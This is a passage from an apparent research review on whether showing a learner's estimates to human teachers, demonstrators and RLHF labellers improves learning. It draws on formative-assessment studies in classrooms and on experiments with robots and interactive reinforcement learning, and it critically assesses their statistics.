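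In Xuan and colleagues' review, programmes that only teachers directed had an average effect of 0.12, compared with 0.31 for programmes in which pupils assessed themselves or each other. Even the 0.12 doesn't isolate the effect of a display, because many of these teachers also gave pupils more feedback. The ranking is also uncertain. An earlier American government review, the Institute of Education Sciences' *Formative assessment and elementary school student academic achievement*, found 23 of 76 relevant studies rigorous enough to rely on. Its reading results, as Xuan and colleagues report them, showed the opposite ranking, with 0.41 for assessment directed by teachers or software and −0.15 for assessment directed by pupils.

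### Evidence on what teachers do with information

All the programmes in the studies that Fuchs and Fuchs pooled gave teachers frequent test results, but they differed in how teachers used them. Espin, Shin and Busch (2000), in a practice guide for the Council for Exceptional Children, describe how one such system, curriculum-based measurement, works. Once or twice a week, the pupil takes a short test, such as reading a passage aloud, that covers the whole year's material. The teacher plots the score on a graph with a line leading to the pupil's goal for the year. One possible rule is to change the teaching whenever the pupil falls below the line three days in a row.

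In about half of the studies, teachers followed set rules for reviewing the data and acting on them, and the average effect was 0.92. Where teachers relied on their own judgement, it was 0.42. Programmes in which teachers graphed each pupil's progress averaged 0.70, compared with 0.26 for those without graphs. Espin and colleagues suggest that graphs lead teachers to analyse the scores more often and more accurately.

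If these differences are real, adding a rule for what to do next can matter as much as the information itself. The comparisons are weak evidence, though, because nobody randomly assigned teachers to use a rule or a graph. The programmes with rules may also have had better training or more enthusiastic researchers. The figures for graphs are also hard to reconcile with the overall average. If the two groups made up all 96 effect sizes, their average would be below 0.70 unless almost every programme used graphs, so the comparison presumably covers only some of the results or weights them differently.

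A rule can also leave the hardest decision, what to change, to the teacher. *The Effects of Frequent Curriculum-Based Measurement and Evaluation* (Fuchs, Deno and Mirkin, 1984) tested a system with a strict rule for when a teacher had to change a pupil's programme, but a single reading score doesn't show what to change. Espin and colleagues contrast it with tests of separate skills, such as matching letters to sounds, which do show what the pupil needs but have less evidence of reliability. The same trade-off applies to displays in AI training. People would learn from a single accuracy figure that something is wrong with a reward model, whereas seeing its prediction for a particular pair would let them identify what it gets wrong.

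Xuan and colleagues compared programmes in which teachers used assessment results to adapt lessons to different pupils with programmes in which teachers only kept track of the results. The average effect was 0.24 across 29 studies with adaptation and 0.05 across nine without it. After allowing for other differences between the studies, the effect was 0.13 larger with adaptation. They cite a study by Slavin and colleagues in which fifth-grade reading improved in schools where teachers adjusted their lessons, but not where teachers only understood the data.

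The 0.13 gain might come from better-trained teachers rather than from teachers acting on what they saw. Of the programmes in which teachers adapted their lessons, 94% also trained the teachers, so Xuan and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects statistically. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness and Features of Formative Assessment in US K-12 Education*, compared programmes with planned, unplanned, mixed and no adjustment of teaching and found no significant difference between them. Xuan and colleagues suspect that splitting the studies into four groups left too few in each to detect one.

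The closest classroom equivalent of showing a value estimate is Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers. Pupils often practise maths with tutoring software that estimates which skills each of them has learned and uses this estimate to choose problems. Without Lumilo, the teacher can't see the estimate. The glasses show the teacher information drawn from this estimate in real time, with symbols above pupils' heads when, for instance, they are struggling or misusing the software's hints. *Student Learning Benefits of a Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool in AI-Enhanced Classrooms* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2018) reports a test of Lumilo with 286 pupils in 18 classes.

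Some teachers taught as usual, some wore glasses with a simpler monitoring tool, and some had the full analytics. Pupils learned more when their teachers had the full analytics than in the other two conditions, and the gap between stronger and weaker pupils narrowed. The software taught all the pupils in every condition, so this experiment comes much closer than most to isolating the effect of what the teacher sees. The simpler glasses also make it less likely that novelty explains the result. But this is a single experiment with eight teachers, who could walk over and help however they liked, which a labeller comparing a fixed pair of answers cannot do.

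### When teachers see the results and carry on as before

Teachers get much less out of interim tests, which many American school districts give every few months to track pupils' progress towards the annual exam. The Hechinger Report's *Researchers blast data analysis for teachers to help students* (2022) describes a review of the research on these tests by Susan Brookhart and Charles DePascale, two specialists in educational measurement. Two randomised experiments found weak gains in maths and none in reading. Two other studies with comparison groups found no significant effect.

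Hill (2020), in *Does Studying Student Data Really Raise Test Scores?*, reached a similar conclusion about programmes that have teachers study test results together. Researchers had tested ten such programmes in hundreds of schools and measured 23 outcomes for pupils. Two outcomes improved significantly, one got significantly worse, and the other 20 showed no significant change. Even if no programme had any effect, about one of the 23 outcomes would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Null results can hide small benefits, but these results show little sign of a large one.

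In a 2016 survey that Hill cites, 94% of American middle-school maths teachers said they had analysed pupils' test results in the previous year, and 15% had spent more than 40 hours on it. In meetings, teachers often picked out topics to return to. But researchers who watched them found that they tended to blame poor results on causes outside the lesson, such as a bad week at home or not studying. When they returned to a topic, they usually taught it the same way as before or handed out more practice questions.

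Part of the problem is the information teachers receive. A dashboard may mark a pupil red for fractions without showing that the pupil adds the denominators. A teacher who sees only the red mark has good reason to repeat the lesson on fractions. Seeing the answer "two fifths" would let the teacher choose an example that exposes the mistake. But even with detailed information, teachers need to know how to respond. The two more successful programmes that Hill mentions gave teachers extra help. One, in the Netherlands, combined computer-based tests with feedback on teaching and personalised assignments for pupils. The other trained teachers in mathematics and in how pupils think about it.

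Reviews of programmes that train teachers to use data are more encouraging. *The effect of teacher data use professional development interventions on student achievement* (2025) found an average effect of 0.41 across 27 studies, but studies of the programmes that should in theory have worked best tended to be the most open to bias. *Ongoing Teacher Support for Data-Based Individualization*, which covers pupils with academic difficulties, found an effect of 0.86 on teachers' knowledge, skills, beliefs and practice but only 0.31 on pupils' achievement. NIoT's *Data Informed Professional Learning* (2026), a British summary of the evidence, adds that the gains for pupils often come from projects supported by researchers rather than from ordinary schools.

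The teachers in Hill's review could have taught differently but mostly didn't. This suggests that in AI training, even people who are free to choose their examples may gain little from seeing the value estimate if they don't know which response would be better.

### Teaching to the indicator

Teachers who do respond to assessment results may focus on the scores rather than on what pupils understand. Hill's notes from school meetings describe a heavy focus on "watch list" pupils, whom the school expected to fail the state reading test or barely pass it. This attention may well have helped those pupils, and it also served the school's pass rate. But it took up time that the teachers could have spent on questions about teaching the whole class, such as how to get pupils to use more evidence in their explanations.

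Black and Wiliam describe how an important external test can dominate a teacher's own assessments. When British schools required teachers to carry out their own assessments, the teachers imitated the external tests. As a result, they could often predict how pupils would do in the exam while knowing too little about what those pupils needed to learn. In a 2012 Education Week article about a study of quarterly tests, a researcher similarly warned that reforms focused on state test scores risk "equating the test with real learning".

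A displayed value estimate could become a target in the same way. Suppose a household robot shows how confident it is about where its owner wants the dishes. An owner who enjoys watching the confidence rise could keep demonstrating with plates, which the robot already knows how to place, and neglect the serving bowls, which are harder. The displayed confidence would rise steadily, but the robot would learn almost nothing.

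### Expectations and discouraging feedback

Wrong information about a pupil can also do harm. Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. Their *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) reported that in the youngest classes these pupils gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates did. Other psychologists criticised the test and the analysis. Jussim and Harber's *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005) reviewed 35 years of later research and concluded that teachers' expectations are sometimes self-fulfilling but that the effects are usually small.

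The experiment gave teachers a false prediction about pupils they could also observe directly. People training an AI system may have only the display to go on. If it wrongly indicates that the system has learned a rule, they will probably move on, and the mistake will survive because nobody gives the examples that would correct it. The false belief affects learning differently here than in schools, because the person stops teaching the rule instead of giving the learner extra encouragement.

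Feedback can also lower pupils' performance. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effect sizes from experiments that told people how they had done on a task. Performance improved by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it got worse in more than a third of cases.

An experiment by Butler, which Black and Wiliam describe, suggests one reason. Butler gave 48 Israeli 11-year-olds the same kinds of written task in three sessions. Pupils who received only individual comments raised their scores by about a third after the first session and kept the gain. Those who also received a grade did steadily worse, and the low achievers among them lost interest. The grade seems to have drawn pupils' attention from the task to how they compared with others.

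This problem mostly disappears when the learner is a reward model, which doesn't lose interest after a bad mark. But the labeller is still human, and one who keeps seeing that the model predicted a different choice could easily take the display as a grade on their own work, particularly if the company also uses agreement to decide which labellers to keep. The labeller might then suffer the harm that Butler found in pupils, in addition to any anchoring.

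### Where the comparison with AI training breaks

A maths teacher can look at pupils' wrong answers fairly safely because the teacher knows the right ones independently of the pupils. If the teacher makes a mistake, a textbook or the final exam can reveal it.

A labeller's own preference is the standard, so no such check exists. If a labeller prefers poem B, sees an 88% prediction for poem A and switches, the data will show a correct prediction. Checking the reward model against other labellers won't reveal the problem if they saw the same predictions. The classroom evidence doesn't show how often this would happen, because nearly all of it concerns subjects where researchers could mark the final test.

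Marking essays is a closer classroom parallel, since the quality of an essay depends partly on the teacher's judgement. Demonstrating a personal preference is also closer, since someone teaching a robot to organise their kitchen is the only authority on what they want. But they often have a firm idea of where the plates go before the robot moves, and they can see from the finished kitchen whether the robot has learned this. The table sets out these parallels and where each one fails.

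| | Classroom | Demonstrations | RLHF | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher** | Someone who knows the subject | Someone who shows the system what they want | One labeller among many | A maths teacher can check the answer elsewhere. A labeller's judgement is the standard, so a display can change the standard itself. |
| **Pupil** | A child, who may lose interest or seek help | A program with a belief about the person's preferences | A reward model, which later trains the chatbot | The program doesn't get discouraged, but it may make mistakes that no child would make. |
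| **Test** | A quiz or a weekly reading score | A predicted action or an attempt at the task | A predicted choice or a score for each answer | A quiz has an answer key. A predicted choice has only the labeller's own answer to check it against. |
| **Curriculum** | Topics and examples that the teacher can reorder | Situations that the person often chooses | Pairs that the software usually chooses | A teacher can respond with a better example. A labeller normally has to judge the next pair on the list. |
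| **Feedback to the pupil** | Comments, marks and new explanations | The demonstration itself | A click on the better answer | A comment can explain a mistake. A click says which answer is better but not why. |

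## Showing the estimate to people who give demonstrations

Schoolteachers often don't change how they teach after seeing test results. People teaching machines do adjust to what they see, but this doesn't always help. In the closest direct test, the sorting experiment by Huang and colleagues, the same display improved learning for one kind of learner, made no difference for another and worsened it for a third.

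### The prediction and its speed

Once the teacher has picked up an object, the display shows the bin that the learner expects them to use. In symbols, a learner with belief $b(\theta)$ predicts this action in situation $s$:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \int p(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The speed of its movement shows its confidence:

$$v = v_{\max} \int p(\hat a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)\, d\theta$$

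How much this reveals depends on the object. In the earlier example, the "nearest bin" and "matching shape" rules favoured different bins, and the learner moved at 73% of top speed. If they had favoured the same bin, it would have moved at 90%, however it divided the probability between the two rules. A teacher who picked only objects for which the rules agree would see fast, correct predictions every time and might conclude that the learner had understood the task.

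### Simulated teachers

Huang and colleagues first tried the display on simulated teachers, which were given the learner's update rule but not its starting beliefs or the features it could use. The more sophisticated teacher assigned a probability to each possible learner and revised the probabilities after every prediction. The simpler one assumed the learner started with no preference between rules, and revised that assumption only when a prediction contradicted it. Both chose the example they expected to raise the learner's accuracy most.

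The learner had one of three faults: it started with a misleading belief, lacked a feature, or learned separate weights for each bin. It couldn't learn the task with either of the last two. The display led to better examples only when the fault was the starting belief. The display had a wider effect on teachers' estimates of the learner's performance, which were much too high without it and mostly accurate with it.

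These teachers had two advantages that people lack. The sophisticated teacher's list of possible learners always included the real one, whereas Aboody and colleagues' human teachers hadn't thought of some of the rules that learners were considering. The simulated teachers could also judge speed precisely, with a typical error of 5% of top speed. Suppose a teacher thinks the learner is ten times more likely to have started with the two rules at 50% each than at 80% and 20%. When the rules disagree, a 50/50 learner would move at 47.5% of top speed and an 80/20 learner at 73%. By the paper's formulas, seeing only the direction would reduce the odds in favor of 50/50 from 10 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Seeing the speed as well would make the teacher almost certain that the learner had started at 80/20.

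### The online study

Huang and colleagues then recruited 87 people online. The screen showed two rings of objects around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants practised, passed a quiz on these rules, and then taught the rules to a learner with as few examples as they could. Each person taught one kind of learner twice, first without the display and then with it. The table gives the effects of adding the display.

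| Learner | Effect on learning | Effect on the examples people gave | Effect on people's picture of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform prior** (no initial preference between rules) | No significant difference | No clear change | More accurate for both rings |
| **Biased prior** (strongly prefers the nearest bin) | Better | More from the outer ring | No significant improvement reported |
| **Missing feature** (cannot represent shape) | Worse | More from the outer ring, and more in total | More accurate for the outer ring |

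Huang and colleagues measured learning as the average probability that the learner gave to the correct bin. They measured how accurately people judged the learner by asking them how well it had understood each rule and comparing their answers with its actual performance.

The biased learner was right about the inner ring but wrong about the outer one. People could easily see this from its predictions, and they responded by giving it more of the outer-ring examples it needed. The learner with a uniform prior had no specific misconception to correct, so people had less to gain from seeing its predictions.

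The learner without the shape feature also got the outer ring wrong, and people sensibly gave it more outer-ring examples. Those examples probably did harm because the learner could only treat them as evidence against the nearest-bin rule, which was correct for the inner ring. Suppose the learner gives that rule a probability of 80% and gives 20% to objects going into bins at random. Seeing one outer-ring object go into a distant bin lowers the rule's probability to about 38%. The learner's average probability of the right bin for inner-ring objects then falls from 79% to 55%. Kamalaruban and colleagues' teaching program made a similar mistake when it kept demonstrating the police lane to a learner that couldn't represent the rule.

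People eventually realised that this learner could not learn the outer-ring rule, but only after giving it more examples than they had without the display. So a display that gives people a more accurate picture of a learner can still waste their time. In the questionnaire, participants found it much easier to tell what the learner didn't know when they could see its predictions, but not significantly easier to choose informative examples or to know when to stop.

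For some participants, the learner always moved at the same speed, so they saw its prediction but not its confidence. This made no significant difference to learning or to which examples people chose and how many they gave. People who couldn't see the confidence tended to overestimate how well the learner had learned the outer-ring rule, but they found it easier to decide when to stop.

The evidence for the effects on learning is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests. If 87 people each teach twice, there are 174 final scores, but the test has 1,925 degrees of freedom. The analysis probably treated the learner's performance after every example as a separate observation, although successive scores from one person are closely related. The fixed order is another weakness, because people had already taught the task once when they first saw the display. Huang and colleagues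 put the display second because people who saw it first would have remembered how the learner worked when they later taught without it. Practice may explain some of the improvement with the biased learner, but it doesn't easily explain why learning got worse with the learner that lacked a feature.

The task was also very simple, with three bins and one action per object. The researchers supplied the rules, so participants weren't teaching their own preferences and had no reason to change their minds about the right answer when the learner predicted a different one.

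### The same display on a real robot

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 students and a PR2, a two-armed robot with a movable head. They used only the biased prior, where the display had helped most. The robot turned its head towards the bin it predicted, and nobody told the students what this meant.

Nine students worked out that the gaze reflected what the robot believed about the sorting rule. With the gaze signal, these nine gave more outer-ring examples and the robot learned better. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to show it had understood. Their teaching didn't improve, but they too said the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Almost nobody in either group noticed that the speed of the head movement varied.

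This is a very small study, and the nine may have been more attentive teachers. But the eight who misread the signal show why an experiment that measures only opinions can't establish that a display works. In this case, just one sentence of instructions could have explained the gaze.

### Showing where the learner succeeds and fails

A display can also show how the learner would handle many situations at once. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) tested this, extending an earlier study, *Teaching Human Teachers to Teach Robot Learners* (Zhao, Howard and Sena, 2018). Thirty people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. With the display, they saw the routes the robot would take from 140 starting points, with successful routes in green and failures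 in red.

Sena and Howard measured teaching efficiency, which is the share of starting points from which the robot succeeds, divided by the number of demonstrations. The median rose from 7.6% without the display to 13.4% with it, an improvement of about 80%. Sena and Howard report an improvement of about 180%, but that figure is the new median as a percentage of the old one. At these rates, covering 90% of the starting points would take about 12 demonstrations without the display and seven with it. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next brought no further significant gain.

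It isn't always possible to show every case. In their second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. Each attempt took the robot about 25 seconds, so testing the whole tray would have taken around 42 minutes. Sena and Howard divided the workers into four groups, which differed in what they saw during teaching:

- Workers who saw no attempts had an average efficiency of 12.8%.
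- Workers who saw the robot repeat the plant they had just demonstrated reached 13.9%.
- Workers who chose which plants the robot should attempt reached 15.3%.
- Workers who saw it attempt the four corner plants and the central one after every demonstration reached 23.5%.

Seeing the robot repeat what it had just learned helped very little, and letting people choose their own tests helped little more. The five fixed tests worked because they covered the whole tray. But the efficiency score counts demonstrations, not minutes, and five attempts take about two minutes. If that time counted towards the 15-minute limit on each session, workers in this group could have given at most seven demonstrations. The first few demonstrations usually teach the most, so giving fewer would have raised their score even if they had learned nothing from the display.

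Both displays showed what the robot could do, not its estimate of what people wanted, because the robot was learning to copy movements. The software could mark a route red because hitting an obstacle is a failure whoever is teaching. Software can't mark mistakes in a value estimate this way, since only the teacher knows the right answer.

### Prompting the teacher at the right moment

People don't always watch a display. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, asked ten people to correct a robot arm with a joystick while playing a game on a screen that faced another way. The robot held a probability $b(g)$ for each possible goal $g$, such as the upper or lower shelf. Augmented-reality glasses drew a path to each goal, in brighter orange for more probable goals. A wristband squeezed and vibrated when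 the following quantity passed a threshold:

$$C(s) = \sum_g b(g)\,\big[Q_g(s,a_g) - Q_g(s,a_r)\big]$$

Here $a_g$ is the best action if the goal is $g$, $a_r$ is the action the robot is about to take, and $Q_g$ is the total reward an action leads to. $C(s)$ is therefore the reward the robot expects to lose by acting without knowing the goal. $C(s)$ is close to zero far from the shelves, because the same movement suits both shelves. It rises as the arm gets close and has to go up or down.

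Compared with an ordinary screen, the glasses alone didn't significantly reduce the time people spent correcting the robot, but the glasses and wristband together did. The combination also raised teaching efficiency, measured as the robot's final probability for the right goal divided by the time spent teaching. People who wore the wristband, with or without the glasses, scored higher in the game. Every condition gave people some information about the robot's uncertainty, and the ordinary screen showed its full belief and printed alerts. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how to get a teacher's attention, but it can't show whether displaying the belief is better than hiding it.

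### Comparing what the learner learned with what the teacher meant

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) tested messages that appeared after each demonstration. In the study, 150 people taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. For example, they could teach it "blue" by showing it three blue tokens. Participants also typed what they were trying to teach, but the robot couldn't see this text.

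People who saw no message taught the robot 8.9 concepts on average. Those who saw only whether it had learned anything taught it 9.5, which was not significantly more. A third group saw whether the robot had learned *what they meant to teach*, based on a language model's reading of their typed intentions. They taught it 10.5, clearly more than the group that saw no message. The advantage over the simpler message is less certain, because it was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just one direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

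The simpler message may have misled people. Someone who tried to teach "large" with three tokens that happened to be blue would see that the robot had learned something and assume it was "large". But participants who saw the more helpful message didn't report understanding the robot any better. All three groups also watched the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth demonstration, so they all had some indication of what it had learned.

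### Naming what the learner is unsure about

A robot that watches someone carry a mug past a laptop at varying distances can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or forgot about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem as follows:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

The probability of a movement $\tau$ depends on its features $\phi_i$ (such as distance from the laptop), how much the person values each feature ($\theta_i$), and how much they attended to it during the demonstration ($\beta_i$). Value and attention appear only as a product, so the robot can't separate them by watching the demonstration.

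Merker and colleagues asked 12 people for extra demonstrations in three ways. One request gave no further information, one came after the robot showed how it would currently carry a mug, and one included a message naming the feature the robot was uncertain about. The extra demonstrations improved the robot's behaviour only with the message, by 2.1% of the range between the worst and best possible rewards. Behaviour got worse by 1.8% and 1.6% with the other two requests. People who had watched the robot often misidentified what it needed to learn.

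But better demonstrations explain at most part of this difference. After naming the laptop, the software assumed that people were paying attention to it and weighted their demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, behaviour got worse after the message too, by 1.7%. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So a display can also help by giving the *learner* information about what the teacher was responding to. The gain in this experiment relied on the message always naming the right feature, which Merker and colleagues ensured in advance.

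The message didn't reduce workload or the time each demonstration took. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no information, so a survey of preferences would not have shown the difference in learning.

### Benefits that don't depend on the estimate

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and found that people adapt to signs of learning even when the robot isn't learning. In some of these studies, teachers exaggerated their actions or changed their timing in response to a robot that was following a script. In another, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but learned nothing until the end. People who taught this robot placed more importance on varied demonstrations than people who taught a stationary one. Evidence that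 a display changes how people teach therefore doesn't show that the estimate itself is useful.

People may also need help only for a while. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) guided people towards demonstrations that would reduce the robot's uncertainty. After they removed the guidance, the robot learned a new task up to 198% more efficiently. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) found that novices who had practised with visual cues later gave better demonstrations without them than people who had received generic feedback, and some of the benefit lasted two months. However, the cues showed a target chosen by experts, not the robot's own estimate, and each group had only ten people. If training works this well, a company might show its estimates while people learn to teach and hide them afterwards, which would also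 limit anchoring.

Another possibility is to show people what the learner can't do. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), demonstrators received feedback on whether the robot could physically reproduce their movements, and they gradually adapted to its reach and speed. A similar warning might have stopped Huang and colleagues' participants from trying to teach shape to a learner that couldn't represent it. But a robot's reach is easy to calculate, whereas a developer may not know which preferences a reward model can't represent.

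### People who write model answers for a language model

Developers also use demonstrations to train chatbots. Before collecting preference comparisons, they often pay people to write good answers for the language model to imitate. The robot experiments provide some evidence about whether these writers would benefit from seeing what the model has learned.

A language model is probably closest to the learner with the biased prior among Huang and colleagues' three learners. It has learned strong habits from its earlier training, and a writer who can't see them may spend an hour on an answer that the model would have produced anyway. The model is also far more flexible than a learner that only adds up a few features, so it is more likely to be able to represent what the writer wants.

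Writers work under less favourable conditions than the people who taught the sorting learner. Writers often have to answer an assigned question, so knowing that the model handles legal questions badly may not help them. The sorting learner also updated after every example, while developers usually train language models on large batches. If 200 writers see in the same week that the model is too formal, they may all write unusually chatty answers, which could make the next version too chatty.

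A system could show people the model's own draft answer, but the evidence for showing a learner's current behaviour is mixed. Doing so did not help in Merker and colleagues' experiment, and in the plant nursery study it helped only when the tests covered a wide range of cases. A writer might therefore learn more from the model's answers to five varied questions than from its draft for the question they are about to answer. The system could also show a written description of what the model has learned. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people reviewed and corrected what a system had learned from their spoken demonstrations. Its programs became 17% more complete, but the 7% gain in correctness was not significant. These are before-and-after figures, so some of the gain may have come simply from giving the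 system more teaching.

A draft could also influence the answer itself, which Huang and colleagues' display could not do because the software always put the object in the correct bin. One participant in Merker and colleagues' study liked watching the robot first because it was then easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". A writer who treats a draft the same way will fix only the faults they notice, and the model will then learn from its own wording as if a person had chosen it.

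## Showing the estimate to people who rate or compare behaviour

Someone who rates or compares a system's behaviour has fewer choices to make than someone who demonstrates a task, because the system has already produced the behaviour. By the earlier argument, they should gain less from a display. A person watching a learner still decides which of its actions to comment on, and when. Displays have changed those decisions in several experiments, but the changes didn't always help the learner.

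### Gaze that announces the next action

In the computer game Sophie's Kitchen, the player trains a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie tries actions such as picking up the eggs, and the player drags a bar up to send a positive reward or down for a negative one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people play an early version that treated every reward as a judgement of what had just happened. But 15 of them rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. Players could also attach a reward to a particular object, but many stopped after noticing, from watching Sophie, that this had no special effect on learning.

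A later version let players send hints separately, by clicking on an object. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) compared people who played this version with people who could also see Sophie look at the objects it was considering before it acted. The gaze revealed part of Sophie's value estimate, because Sophie picks at random among the actions with the highest estimated value. A player who saw it look at the tray and then the bowl could tell that no single action had the highest estimate.

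Players who saw the gaze timed their hints better. They gave 48% of their hints when at least three actions were tied for best, compared with 36% for players who didn't see it. Both groups gave the rest of their hints when only one or two actions were in contention. The evidence is fairly weak, because Thomaz used one-sided tests, and a two-sided test of the difference between 48% and 36% would give a p-value of about 0.05.

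Better-timed feedback doesn't always improve learning. In the version of this work that Thomaz and Breazeal published in 2008, the gaze reduced redundant hints but didn't further improve Sophie's learning, according to *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015). The display may therefore have saved players some effort without making their feedback more informative overall.

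Gaze can also show a person whether the learner has picked up their feedback correctly. Thomaz tested this with Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face that sometimes misheard people or missed their gestures. Eighteen people taught it the names of three buttons and then told it to switch them all on. For half of them, Leonardo looked at the button it thought they were pointing to and shrugged when it was confused. To check what it had learned, this group asked Leonardo an average of 1.4 times to point to a button, compared with 6.9 times in the other group.

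They also finished sooner, in 105 seconds rather than 176, although this difference was not quite significant. In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the gaze may have affected which sessions had at least two errors. A similar problem can occur with ratings if the software credits one to the wrong action. A display that updated straight after each rating would let the person notice the mistake.

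### More feedback without better learning

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested two displays on people using a method called TAMER to train a program to play Tetris. Trainers press one key to approve of a move (+1) and another to disapprove (−1). From these ratings, the program learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the feedback for making move $a$ when the board is in state $s$. It plays the move with the highest prediction, so $\hat H$ is its value estimate.

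One group of 16 people saw a bar chart of how many lines the program had cleared in each game, and a second group of 19 saw a chart of its uncertainty about each move. Neither chart showed $\hat H$ itself. A control group of 16 saw no chart. Everyone could train the program as often as they liked for seven days. Li and colleagues then had each trained program play 20 games without its trainer.

| Display | Time spent training | Moves during training | Feedback given | Lines cleared per game afterwards |
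|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | 926.5 |
| **Performance** | 220% more | 565% more | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| **Uncertainty** | 128% more | 274% more | 390% more | 645.1 |

The uncertainty display drew the most feedback but produced the worst players, while the performance display produced the best. Neither group's final scores differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 for performance and 0.24 for uncertainty). Fifty-one people are too few to establish the claim in Li and colleagues' abstract that performance increases with the performance display. The increase in feedback is much better supported.

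Going by the group averages, people who saw the performance chart gave about 60% less feedback per move than the control group. They gave more in total only because they trained for much longer. People who saw the uncertainty chart gave about 30% more feedback per move than the control group.

The way the program calculated its uncertainty probably explains much of this. It compared the current board with the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

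$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance to the most similar of these boards, and $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the distances to the next two. Suppose the distances are 10, 20 and 40, which gives an uncertainty of 17.5. If the trainer presses either key, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0, so the three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 6. The drop is the same whether the trainer approves or disapproves, and whether or not they are right.

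Li and colleagues suspect that people began pressing keys to shrink the bar. From early in training, the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of board shapes than the other groups did, and the people in it who gave more focused feedback trained better players. In their 2015 paper, Li and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation that used the control group's feedback but added random approval or disapproval to some of the moves that had received none. With random feedback on 25% of those moves, the programs played about as badly as the uncertainty group's. Random feedback could therefore explain the drop in performance, but the simulation doesn't show that people gave it.

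In the uncertainty group, people who scored higher on a test of empathy tended to train worse players, with a correlation of −0.73. They may have been more eager to help a program that seemed unsure. But Li and colleagues tested many such correlations, so this one could easily be a coincidence.

Sophie's gaze also showed uncertainty, but players responded to it more sensibly. One likely reason is that the gaze pointed to a specific choice, such as tray or bowl, which a player who knew the recipe could settle. The Tetris chart showed only that the program was uncertain, and any keypress appeared to reduce that uncertainty. A display of uncertainty is safer if people can see what the system is uncertain about and if careless feedback doesn't improve the displayed number.

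### Ratings that depend on the learner

People already take a learner's ability into account when they rate it. A music teacher may praise a beginner for getting through a simple tune and say nothing when an advanced pupil does the same. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that people also rated an artificial learner's behaviour more favourably when it improved on what the learner had done before. Such feedback is called "policy-dependent" because it depends on the learner's policy, which is its current way of choosing actions.

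Their learning method, COACH, interprets a rating as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total it can expect if it uses that policy to choose the first action too. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than what the learner would do on average.

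Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the learner chooses the good action 20% of the time, its average is 0.2, so the good action has an advantage of 0.8 and the bad one −0.2. Once it chooses the good action 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. A person who rates actions by their advantage therefore gives less and less praise for the same good action as the learner improves. TAMER treats ratings as fixed scores for actions, so it could interpret the fading praise as a sign that the action had become worse, while COACH would interpret it correctly.

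The early study of Sophie's Kitchen partly fits this account. About 70% of players' rewards were positive, and most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. They may have been judging Sophie against low expectations. But some players told Thomaz and colleagues that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback, so they may have been encouraging it instead.

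A display could make such ratings better or worse, depending on how the system interprets them. Without one, people must guess how good the learner is, and two people with different guesses may rate the same action differently. If both can see that the learner already chooses the right action 90% of the time, their expectations will be more alike. That would help a method like COACH. But the display could harm a method that treats ratings as fixed scores, because people who see that the learner has mastered an action may stop praising it.

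Comparisons largely avoid this problem. If a person compares two actions in the same situation, the learner's average $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for both, so subtracting one advantage from the other cancels it. A labeller who thinks highly of a chatbot and one who doesn't may give the goldfish poems different marks out of ten but still agree on which poem is better.

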